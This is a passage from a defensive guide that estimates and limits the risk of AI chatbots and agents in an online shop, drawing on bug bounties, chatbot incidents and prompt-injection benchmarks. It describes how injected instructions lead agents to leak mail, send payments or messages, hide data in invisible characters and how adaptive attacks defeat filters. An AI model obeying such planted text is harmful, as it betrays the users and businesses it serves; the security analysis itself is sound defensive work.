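Google announced a new reward programme for flaws in its AI products in October 2025. The highest reward before bonuses is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An attack that steals sensitive data from the same products earns up to $15,000. Bonuses can bring the total for one report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists rewards of up to $5,000 for attacks that help someone carry out phishing or that steal a model.

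The programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), Google's announcement of the programme, asks people to report content problems through the feedback button in each product. It explains that this records details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

Google also seems to pay for what a prompt injection achieves, not for showing that a model will follow one. It lists prompt injection as out of scope, but offers a $20,000 reward for controlling someone's account. The examples in Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* fit this reading. They include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an attack that summarises a user's emails and sends them to a stranger.

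Microsoft and Google both care most about harm to someone other than the person typing, but they disagree about much of the rest. Microsoft puts stealing another user's data and acting on that user's behalf in the same row, whereas Google pays more for reports of attacks that change an account than for those that steal data. Microsoft rates the theft of a highly confidential model as Critical, but Google pays one of its smaller rewards for reporting it. Each scale partly reflects what the company has to lose and which reports it wants to attract. A shop that rents its model, for example, has no model for anyone to steal. Shops therefore shouldn't copy either scale line by line.

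Neither scale can replace an estimate of loss, because a rating describes a flaw and leaves out how many people an attacker would reach, how much each would lose and how long the attack would last. Microsoft, for example, distinguishes between attacks that need no clicks and attacks that need one. An attack that needs a click will work less often, but a victim who clicks loses just as much. A team that reads "Important" as "less harmful" is confusing how often an attack works with how much harm it does when it works.

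TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Google's total payments for AI-related reports at $890,000. Google paid this money for information about flaws, so the total doesn't measure how much the flaws would have harmed its users.

The returns bot also shows a gap in Microsoft's rows for prompt injection. A customer who lies to the bot uses his own account and takes the shop's money, so he doesn't touch another user's data or privileges. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* fit this case better, because they define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when used in an unexpected way. Such risks are often inherent to the feature, so the company should usually protect the feature against exploitation at scale rather than switch it off. For example, the shop can't remove the bot's ability to pay refunds,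 because the bot exists to pay them.

### Chatbots with little reach

Three well-known incidents give an idea of what a chatbot can cost a company when it can do little except talk.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and then asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

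The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, calculated that the flights should have cost C$979.48. It awarded Moffatt the difference of C$650.88, with C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

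The case shows that a chatbot with no power to pay anyone can still cost its owner money, even when nobody attacks it, because customers may rely on what it tells them. It isn't evidence about language models in particular, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of program the chatbot was. The shop's product bot can also cost the shop money if customers rely on its wrong answers. The University of Sydney (2026), discussing a Woolworths assistant, notes that an assistant can give outdated prices if its answers aren't properly tied to current data.

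The loss from one wrong answer is small, but the answer may be the same for everyone who asks. If 1,000 other passengers had relied on the same advice and each had lost as much as Moffatt did, their damages would have totalled C$650,880. The decision doesn't say whether anyone else was affected.

The second incident was at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), software engineer Chris White asked the dealer's chatbot to write code, and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people began trying to make the bot misbehave. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the bot also said the offer was legally binding. The offer was not binding, and neither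 article suggests that anyone got a car for that price.

Colombia One's *Dealership AI Chatbot Sells Car for $1* (2024) reports that Bakke's post drew more than 20 million views. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the bot had never disclosed confidential data and that far more attempts had failed than succeeded, although people had kept trying for hours. He had an interest in saying so, but the reporter looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused.

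Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's promise, but the dealer apparently did not. This is probably because Moffatt believed a plausible answer, and the tribunal found it reasonable for him to do so. Someone who has just instructed a bot to accept his offers would find it harder to argue that he relied on its reply. This is only a guess about how a court would see it, and the answer may vary by country.

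In January 2024 the delivery company DPD had a similar embarrassment. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get its chatbot to put him through to a person, so he asked it for a joke and then a poem about how bad it was. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot produced both and also swore when he asked it to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chatbot. The chatbot seemed to be working again within days, and the article mentions no financial loss.

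The only known payment resulting from these incidents is therefore C$812.02, though the companies must also have spent staff time on them. But three cases can't show the most that a chatbot with little reach could cost. These became famous because they were funny or because somebody went to a tribunal, and a company has little reason to disclose a loss that isn't already public.

It is better to record embarrassment separately from money than to invent a price for 20 million views. Similarly, the UK government considers seven kinds of impact when it rates national risks, and only one of them is economic. A shop might have one line for money and another for "people share rude screenshots for a week". A manager can then decide how much the second line matters without disputing a made-up figure.

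Embarrassment can be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that in February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about the James Webb telescope in a promotional video, and the company lost $109 billion of its market value in a day. But investors were watching that product closely, and a fall in the share price isn't money that the company pays out. A rude poem is unlikely to do comparable damage to an online shop. A bank or a hospital might have more to fear, since its customers need to trust what it tells them.

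The incidents also suggest how long different problems go unnoticed. Fullpath learned of the prank within about a day, from an automatic alert about unusual traffic and a post an employee had seen. The pranksters were showing off, which made the prank easier to detect. Air Canada admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading only in February 2023, almost three months after Moffatt had read them. A thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so a team that bases its "days until stopped" on famous pranks will probably choose too small a number.

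### Dangerous answers

The rule of imagining an attacker with direct control of the tools doesn't work for a feature that has no tools. The product bot can't send or change anything, but the model behind it may be able to explain how to make a poison. If a jailbreak gets the model to do so, no permission or spending limit controls what the user does with the instructions.

For this kind of harm, the team can estimate how much the feature adds by comparing what someone could do with its answers to what they could do with the sources already available to them. Google and Microsoft have both used versions of this test. Google's reward programme criteria, published in 2023, excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. Microsoft's list of concerning content includes material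 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm that contains information "not readily available publicly".

The test is easy to apply to the customer's question about mixing drain cleaner with bleach. The bottle probably has a warning about this, so the answer gives a poisoner almost no new information. The answer may also stop an honest customer from hurting himself, so refusing could do more harm than answering.

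Many teams will also point out that a determined user could ask the same model somewhere else, which is a fair argument if the other service is equivalent. But the company that makes the model may filter dangerous requests on its own service and close the accounts of people who keep making them, while the shop's bot answers anonymous visitors. In that case, the shop's bot gives users a way around the maker's checks.

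The feature's own data can also change the estimate. Suppose a chemicals supplier connects its internal manufacturing manuals to a support bot. The bot may use the same model as the shop, but it can now disclose instructions that aren't public anywhere.

Asking whether each fact is already public is too narrow a test. A beginner with twenty published papers may not know which ones are wrong or how to combine them. A model could help him a great deal by picking out the right steps and answering questions when something fails, even if it never reveals a secret. Google's 2023 criterion could exclude such help because the answers were already online. Microsoft's broader category for malicious uses could include it, because it covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed for harmful activities. Microsoft's category seems closer to what matters, although it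 is harder to apply.

The direct way to measure added harm is to give two similar groups the same task, let one use the model while the other has only public sources, and compare the results. Researchers studying the most dangerous subjects would have to substitute harmless tasks. A shop can't run this experiment for a product bot, but it can ask the maker of its model for any such results, and then concentrate on whether its own feature provides data or anonymity that the maker's service doesn't.

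If the feature does add something substantial, the formula can't give a maximum. Each answer counts as one act, but the loss depends on what the user does afterwards and may fall on people unconnected to the company. Even a feature with hardly any reach can therefore pose a threat with no known limit. For most shops the added harm will be close to nothing, but the team should write down why it thinks so, because a new model or set of documents could change that.

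The test doesn't suit every kind of harmful content. Microsoft also lists content that encourages self-harm, without asking whether the same words are available elsewhere. Encouragement can hurt a vulnerable person even if it contains no information, so the estimate should depend on who is likely to use the feature. Vulnerable people may rarely use a shop's product bot, but developers of a chatbot for a school or counselling service should expect them and include the harm a bad answer could do to them.

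## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

One wave of false claims could cost the shop £24,000 through its returns bot. Before the shop decides what to spend on preventing that, it needs some idea of how often such attacks would succeed. The frequency splits into two parts:

successful attacks per year = attempts per year × success rate per attempt

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Researchers and developers publish many such rates. The number of real attempts is harder to find, because it depends on how many people would try to attack this shop. It helps to estimate the two separately, because a new model can quickly change the success rate and a forum post can multiply the attempts.

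The team must count attacks in the same unit it used to estimate the loss. The £24,000 covers a wave of 600 false claims, so the shop has to count waves. Multiplying 600 successful claims by £24,000 would give £14.4 million, sixty times what the bot could pay out on all eligible orders combined.

### Cheap attempts

Suppose a defence stops 99% of the malicious emails sent to the staff assistant. That sounds good, but an email costs nothing to send, and an attacker can send a hundred with different wording. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

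1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a defence cuts each attempt's chance of success to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes effort or carries risk. A customer attacking the returns bot has to use his own account and a real order, so he may give up after a few refusals. Someone who sends emails with a script can make the extra attempts with almost no effort.

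### When tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others, which is rarely quite true in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of an Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

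A likely reason is that a benchmark mixes easy targets with hard ones. If an attack always succeeds against one of 100 test cases and never against the other 99, its success rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after a hundred. Whenever the chance of success varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates how much repetition helps. This only partly reassures a company with one feature, because the company doesn't know whether its feature is one of the 99.

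Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. He may learn from his failures, so that his fiftieth email is better than his first. Once a message works, he can send it again, or other people can copy it. The formula is therefore most useful for estimating whether any attack will succeed, but it is a poor guide to how many more will follow. If a developer has published success rates for several numbers of attempts, the team should use those instead.

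### Filters, labels, training and monitoring

An *input filter* checks outside text before the model reads it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some filters are small classifiers that score the text and drop or flag anything that looks like an injection. Others use a language model to clean the text. Both have to recognise an attack from the way it is written.

A developer can also mark outside text as data, for example by putting labels around it or repeating the user's request after it. Microsoft calls its version *spotlighting*. Marking is easy to add because it changes just the prompt, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as data.

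Developers can train the model itself to resist injections. In SecAlign, they show the model prompts that contain an injection, each with one answer that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection, and train it to favour the first. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a more aggressive approach for the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent, rewarding it for success, and then trained the agent to ignore the attacks this model found. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before outsiders do, partly because its attacker model has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

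In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) change how a model weighs its input. Language models contain many *attention heads*, components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Shilov and colleagues give each head a set of adjustable gates that can reduce the weight of untrusted text. The surrounding software marks which text is untrusted, so the model doesn't have to infer it. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gates add only 18,432 adjustable numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. A shop that rents its model can't install either defence, but it can ask the supplier what kind of training the model has had.

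Monitoring mostly limits the number of attempts. If the shop blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, an attacker whose emails each have a 1% chance of success has a 9.6% chance of getting in, compared with 63% if he could send a hundred. Blocking works only if the shop recognises the failed attempts and the attacker can't open another email account. It works better on the returns bot, where a customer needs an account and an order history.

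Large developers can also learn from attacks on their users. OpenAI feeds the techniques it observes in real attacks back into its testing and training. Willison, who is sceptical of most filters, liked this part of OpenAI's plan because a company that can watch its whole user base may notice a new attack quickly, although the first users attacked would still be harmed.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

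The usual way to measure a success rate is to run the same set of attacks against every system. This takes few resources and makes results easy to compare. But a filter may block those attacks because of phrasing they share, which a real attacker can change.

Ma and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They tested ten defences on five models, starting from two existing benchmarks in which an agent does ordinary jobs, such as banking, travel booking and shopping, with working tools in a simulated environment. For the fixed test, they used an attack that came with one of the benchmarks. For the adapted test, a language model revised each attack over six rounds. It wasn't told which defence it faced or exactly what the user would ask, and its only feedback was how often its last version had succeeded.

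On the agent built with GPT-4o-mini, an injection classifier called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Six rounds of adaptation take little effort. An attacker only needs to be able to place text where the agent will read it, see whether the attack worked, and pay for a few calls to a good model.

Shilov and colleagues found an even larger gap using a different benchmark and a stronger attacker, which they trained to defeat the models. Their results are not directly comparable with those of Ma and colleagues, but the gap is in the same direction.

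| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProtectAI filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 0% | 97% | Shilov and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign | 0% | 85% | Shilov and colleagues |
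| GPT-OSS-20B | Heads of Security | 0% | 10% | Shilov and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None added | 0% | 36% | Shilov and colleagues |

On the fixed test, GPT-OSS-20B looked perfectly safe without any added defence. A team that relied on that test could not have told a model that falls to nearly every adapted attack from one that stops nine out of ten. The 10% success rate against the gates also depends on the attack used. When Shilov and colleagues used an attack with full access to the model's internals, the gates roughly tripled the computing power needed to reach a 50% success rate, but the attack still reached it.

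The rate also depends on how hard the attacker works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), as described by Willison, attacked 12 published defences with much more effort than Ma and colleagues used. Its automated attacks defeated PIGuard 71% of the time and most of the other defences more than 90% of the time. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund beat all 12 defences. The attack success rate against PIGuard is therefore 0%, 28% or 71%, depending on the attacker and the model PIGuard protects.

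In AutoDojo's tests, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any filter tested on that model would have looked excellent. A buyer assessing a vendor's claims should therefore ask for the success rate without the filter as well as with it. The rate also depended heavily on how specific the user's request was. On GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all the details, but 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, because the attacker's text could then look like an ordinary part of the job. An employee who tells the staff assistant to "deal with this email" is making the second kind of request.

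### What developers reported in 2026

A *system card* is a developer's description of how it tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results, which come from another Gray Swan benchmark and include some competitors' models.

| Model | 1 attempt | Up to 15 attempts |
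|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.0% |

These large differences suggest that choosing a more resistant model can lower the attack success rate more than adding a filter to a weak one. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and its own models did best. A shop should look for the newest card that covers the model it rents, since figures like these go out of date within months.

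Attacks on the same model can succeed at very different rates in different products. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have been practically certain to succeed long before then, so the simple formula exaggerates here too. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

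Even for one kind of work, the estimated success rate depends on the test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In a coding environment, according to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. A shop that used the headline figure of 0.5% could underestimate the success rate by a factor of fourteen.

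For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. This result can't rule out a success rate of up to about 2%, because even at a true rate of 2.3%, 129 independent scenarios would contain no successes about 5% of the time. That estimate also assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, which they probably won't, because attackers will look for whatever the test left out. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% rate, measured against an attacker who combined several known techniques, as a meaningful risk.

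### Customers who want an undue refund

Most of these tests involve a stranger hiding text in something the model reads, but the returns bot's attackers are its own customers. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested how easily customers could talk a service bot into refunds and favours its rules didn't allow.

Zhang wrote 100 attack messages, along with scenarios for ten types of business, and sent them to five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Two models then graded each reply from 0 to 5 on how far the bot went along with the customer. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

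| Type of business | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline support | about 56% |
| Hotel front desk | about 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | roughly 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare portal, second-hand marketplace | roughly 2–6% |

The success rate also varied by model. After adjusting for the type of business and the grader, Zhang estimated it at 26.5% for DeepSeek, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a shop can't assume that an upgrade will make its bot harder to cheat.

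The ranking of the businesses is less certain than it looks in the table. The test used 100 messages for ten businesses, so each rate is based on about ten messages, and the airline messages may have been more persuasive. The graders, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also two of the models tested. Zhang advises treating the results as comparisons within the benchmark, not as rates for real companies.

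A more basic limit is that Zhang's bots, unlike the returns bot, could only talk. They had no payment software or order records, and Zhang graded only their first reply. A real bot might promise a refund that the payment software then blocks, which would lower the rate of successful theft. A real customer can also keep arguing after the first refusal, which would raise it. And the test messages were written to push the bots into breaking their rules, whereas a customer who falsely claims that his parcel never arrived is asking the bot to apply them. The shopping hotline's 13–17% is a reasonable starting estimate for customers who try to manipulate the bot, but it is almost no help in estimating how often those who just lie would succeed.

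### Is a partial filter worth having?

In October 2025 Willison wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for whatever still gets through, however obscure. By that standard, a filter that stops 95% of attacks is well short of adequate. He also worries that *defence in depth*, the practice of adding several imperfect layers, can give a false sense of security.

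OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but thinks imperfect defences are worthwhile. If each improvement makes attacks harder and more expensive, fewer should succeed. A company might add that it accepts imperfect protection everywhere else, such as door locks that burglars can pick.

Both positions make sense once the limit on the harm is known. Willison is right about the staff assistant, because one successful attack could expose the whole mailbox, however many others the filter stops, and the harm has no known limit. If the filter stops 95% of attacks, the formula gives an attacker who sends 100 emails a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If his chances flatten out as they did against Opus 4.5, where the success rate on a single try was similar, he still has about a 63% chance.

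The returns bot can lose the shop up to £40 on each false claim. If 200 customers a day make false claims for the full £40, a filter that stops 95% of them cuts the shop's daily loss from £8,000 to £400. Each claim the filter stops saves money whether or not the next one succeeds, so a partial filter is clearly worth considering here. A rule that rejects any filter below 99% would lose most of that saving.

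But the filter doesn't reduce the worst realistic harm by 95%. If a customer finds a story that passes and posts it on a forum, the other 199 can copy it, and the filter may then stop hardly anyone. The loss would rise back towards £24,000, although the payment software would still limit each refund to £40. The shop can count on the filter in ordinary weeks, when a few people make separate attempts, but should leave it out of the worst-case estimate. It should also check that the filter catches polite lies as well as injected instructions.

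### Forecasting without a history

A new feature has no record of attacks to count. People who assess rare dangers, such as accidents at nuclear plants, have long had this problem. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) adapt methods from those assessments to AI. They developed their method to model cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. It multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

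Experts begin with a *base rate*, which is how often something similar has happened in the past. They then estimate each quantity on their own, discuss their answers and revise them privately. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Test results such as attack success rates can inform these estimates, but the experts still have to judge what a benchmark result implies about the real world.

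Finally, a computer picks a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The spread of results from this *Monte Carlo simulation* shows how uncertain the answer is.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer was really thinking about the probabilities they sent him. They secretly falsified three of the twelve, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. One reviewer isn't much evidence, but a shop could easily run the same test. The full process is too slow for most companies, because a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

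The shop can do a small version in an afternoon. Its developers and the head of customer service make these guesses about the staff assistant:

| | Lowest plausible | Best guess | Highest plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attack it in a year | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Attempts by each person | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

Multiplying the three best guesses gives 0.4 successful attacks a year. The lowest values give one in 500 years, and the highest give 100 a year. These extremes are unlikely, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the wide range reflects how little the shop knows.

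The best guesses also give too low an average. Each guess could be much too low but only slightly too high, so the errors don't cancel out. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Applying it to all three rows as a shortcut gives about 6.2 attackers, 23.5 attempts and a success rate of 1.5%. Multiplying the three figures gives about 2.2 successful attacks a year, more than five times the result from the best guesses.

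Even this estimate may be too low, because it treats the rows as unrelated, and an assistant that is easy to attack will probably attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link. They also warn that it probably underestimates risks in which a few extreme cases cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those risks separately. The staff assistant could pose this kind of risk.

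The table still helps show which guess matters most. The highest estimate for the number of attempts is 100 times the lowest, a wider range than for either of the other two guesses. The shop could learn more by searching last year's emails for injected instructions than by debating whether the model's success rate is 1% or 2%.

For the returns bot, the shop has a better base rate. Twice in the past four years, a discount code meant for a few customers has spread through bargain forums. The head of customer service therefore guesses that a trick for getting refunds would spread about once every two years, with a plausible range of once a decade to twice a year. More people may be willing to use a discount code than to lie for a refund, but the same kind of customer would spread codes and refund tricks on the same forums.

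After the launch, the shop can start replacing guesses with its own records, but it should do so slowly. If successful attacks happened at random and averaged three a year, about one year in twenty would pass without any. A first year with no recorded successes is therefore good evidence only against rates above about three a year, and only if the shop would have noticed an attack. It might not, because the thief who empties a mailbox through the staff assistant may leave no trace except a sent email that nobody reads.

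## Capping the harm with permissions, limits and approvals

Filters can make attacks succeed less often, but the shop needs deterministic controls to lower the worst realistic harm. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For refunds, that means in the payment software.

### Taking tools and data away

The simplest control is to remove a tool or a source of data. For the staff assistant, the shop can keep password-reset links out of the mailbox and stop the assistant's window from loading images, which is how data could get out in EchoLeak.

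A team can also give an AI feature access to only part of a source. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant that has to check when its user is free. The assistant can see the times of calendar events but not their descriptions, where somebody else might have planted an instruction.

An attacker can still use whatever tools remain, and a tool that the team removed may return because a developer switches it back on after staff complain, or because the supplier changes it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, and recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

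### Lowering the feature's privileges

An AI feature often runs with the permissions of an employee, or of the whole company, while it reads text from people who don't have those permissions. It is safer to lower the feature's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply part of this rule to their booking assistant, which gets only the calendar access of the user it acts for. A user who asks about a colleague's evening plans learns only what he could have looked up himself. But the assistant still has the user's full access when it reads an event description that a third person wrote.

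The staff assistant's access to the shop's mailbox should depend on who sent the email it is handling. When a message arrives, the shop's software could look up the sender and restrict the search tool to that customer's correspondence before the model reads anything. A search for other people's messages would then return nothing, and an email from someone who has never dealt with the shop would give the assistant no access to the mailbox. If an email includes text from two people, the assistant should have only the access that both of them have.

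This control depends on knowing who the author is, and senders' addresses are easy to forge. An attacker who writes in a real customer's name could make the assistant open that customer's messages. The returns bot is less exposed because its customers log in, so the software can tie each conversation to one account.

### Limits per action and in total

The returns bot already has a £40 limit on each refund but no limit on the number of refunds. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from computer operations, in which a planted log entry causes an agent to restart a service over and over. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down.

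The shop therefore adds a total limit. Its payment software will pay out no more than £2,000 a day on the bot's requests, which is enough for 50 refunds of £40. This lowers the worst realistic harm over three days from £24,000 to £6,000:

£2,000 × 3 = £6,000

| Days until stopped | 200 false claims a day, no total limit | 600 false claims a day, no total limit | Any number of claims, £2,000 daily limit |
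|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £24,000 | £2,000 at most |
| 3 | £24,000 | £72,000 | £6,000 at most |
| 10 | £80,000 | £240,000 | £20,000 at most |

The maximum loss no longer depends on the shop's guess about how many people would copy the trick. The actual loss would probably be below £6,000, since honest refunds use up some of the same allowance.

How much an attack can take depends on how the £2,000 limit is applied. If the allowance resets at midnight, a 72-hour attack starting on Monday afternoon spans four calendar days and can take £8,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period keeps the total to £6,000. The software also has to add up refunds across all the bot's conversations, because a limit of £2,000 per conversation would hardly restrain customers who each claim £40.

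The shop must also decide what happens to the fifty-first claim. If the software passes it to an employee who pays without checking, the shop's losses can exceed £6,000. If the software makes the customer wait, some honest customers will be delayed, and a troublemaker could use up the allowance every morning. How much this matters depends on how much honest customers claim on a busy day.

Reaching the limit also serves as an alarm. If 200 claims were spread evenly over a day, the bot would reach the limit about a quarter of the way through, probably well before anyone in finance opened the refund report. Patient thieves could avoid setting off the alarm by keeping the total just below £2,000, but the limit would still cap the loss.

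### Drafts in place of sent messages

The staff assistant could save its replies as drafts for an employee to send. An attacker then couldn't use it to email himself stolen messages unless an employee sent the draft.

However, the employee may not see everything in the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could get an assistant to encode private information in invisible characters, so an ordinary-looking reply could contain another customer's address. The mail software can remove these characters, but it can't check whether the visible text is true.

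Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against letting an assistant send messages to a user's coworkers without review. The data would stay inside the company, but the assistant could still tell a coworker to ignore a security alert or to approve something dangerous, and the coworker would have some reason to trust the message.

### Why people approve without reading

Many designs rely on a person to approve or refuse what the software does. Meta's Rule of Two requires a person's approval or some other reliable check when a feature has all three of the risky properties the rule lists. Human approval is a strong control in principle, because the software won't act until the person agrees, but its effectiveness depends on how much attention the person pays.

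Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who face constant approval requests can end up saying yes to everything. He adds that caution is no protection, since the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list tired or overloaded reviewers as a safety risk.

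People tend to approve drafts unread partly out of laziness, but also because harmful drafts are so rare. Suppose the shop's employees approve 150 drafts a day, or 37,500 in a year of 250 working days. Even at the shop's higher estimate of 2.2 successful attacks a year, they would see about 17,000 harmless drafts for each harmful one. An employee who approved every draft unread would save time and still be right more than 99.99% of the time.

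Other approvals fail because the person can't judge what he is approving. If an assistant asks before running each command on a computer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most users not to understand the commands. They also describe a coding agent that must ask before downloading software. An attacker could get around this by making the agent add a line of code that requires a malicious package. When the program fails to run, the user may install the package himself.

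OpenAI recommends showing approvers the proposed effect, what it affects and where it goes, not just the name of a familiar service. An employee learns almost nothing from "Allow access to email?" but would probably refuse approval if the prompt read "Send nine other customers' messages to an address that has never written to us?"

Asking users for approval less often should also help. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first uses ordinary code to check whether an action fits a plan based on the user's request. It allows actions that clearly fit. A second model helps score the rest, and the software approves those with high scores, blocks those with low ones and asks the user about those in between. The user gets fewer questions, but an attacker may be able to fool the second model too. A simulated user answered the questions in the tests, so the results don't show what a tired employee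 would do.

Neither Willison nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measure how often people approve without reading, so the shop has no figure for its estimate. It could reasonably count approval as a cap when requests are rare and easy to understand, such as refunds above £40 that a manager sees twice a week. When someone has to approve 150 replies a day, approval is closer to another filter, and the worst-case estimate should assume that a bad draft gets through.

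### Restricted destinations

The company can also limit where money or data may go. Liang and colleagues describe an agent paying a bill using a document that contains the real supplier's account number and a planted instruction to send a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same permitted tool, and both account numbers come from the same document, so a check on the agent's tools can't distinguish the two payments.

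Payment software that pays only accounts on an approved list would reject the fee. It would also reject the first bill from a genuine new supplier until somebody added that supplier's account. The list then becomes the obvious target, so the agent must not be able to edit it.

Letting the staff assistant reply only to the original sender does little on its own, but it works much better when the assistant also has lower privileges. Suppose the assistant can search only the sender's correspondence and reply only to the address in the shop's customer records. An attacker who writes under his own name gets back messages he already has. If he forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer, who may be puzzled but receives only their own data.

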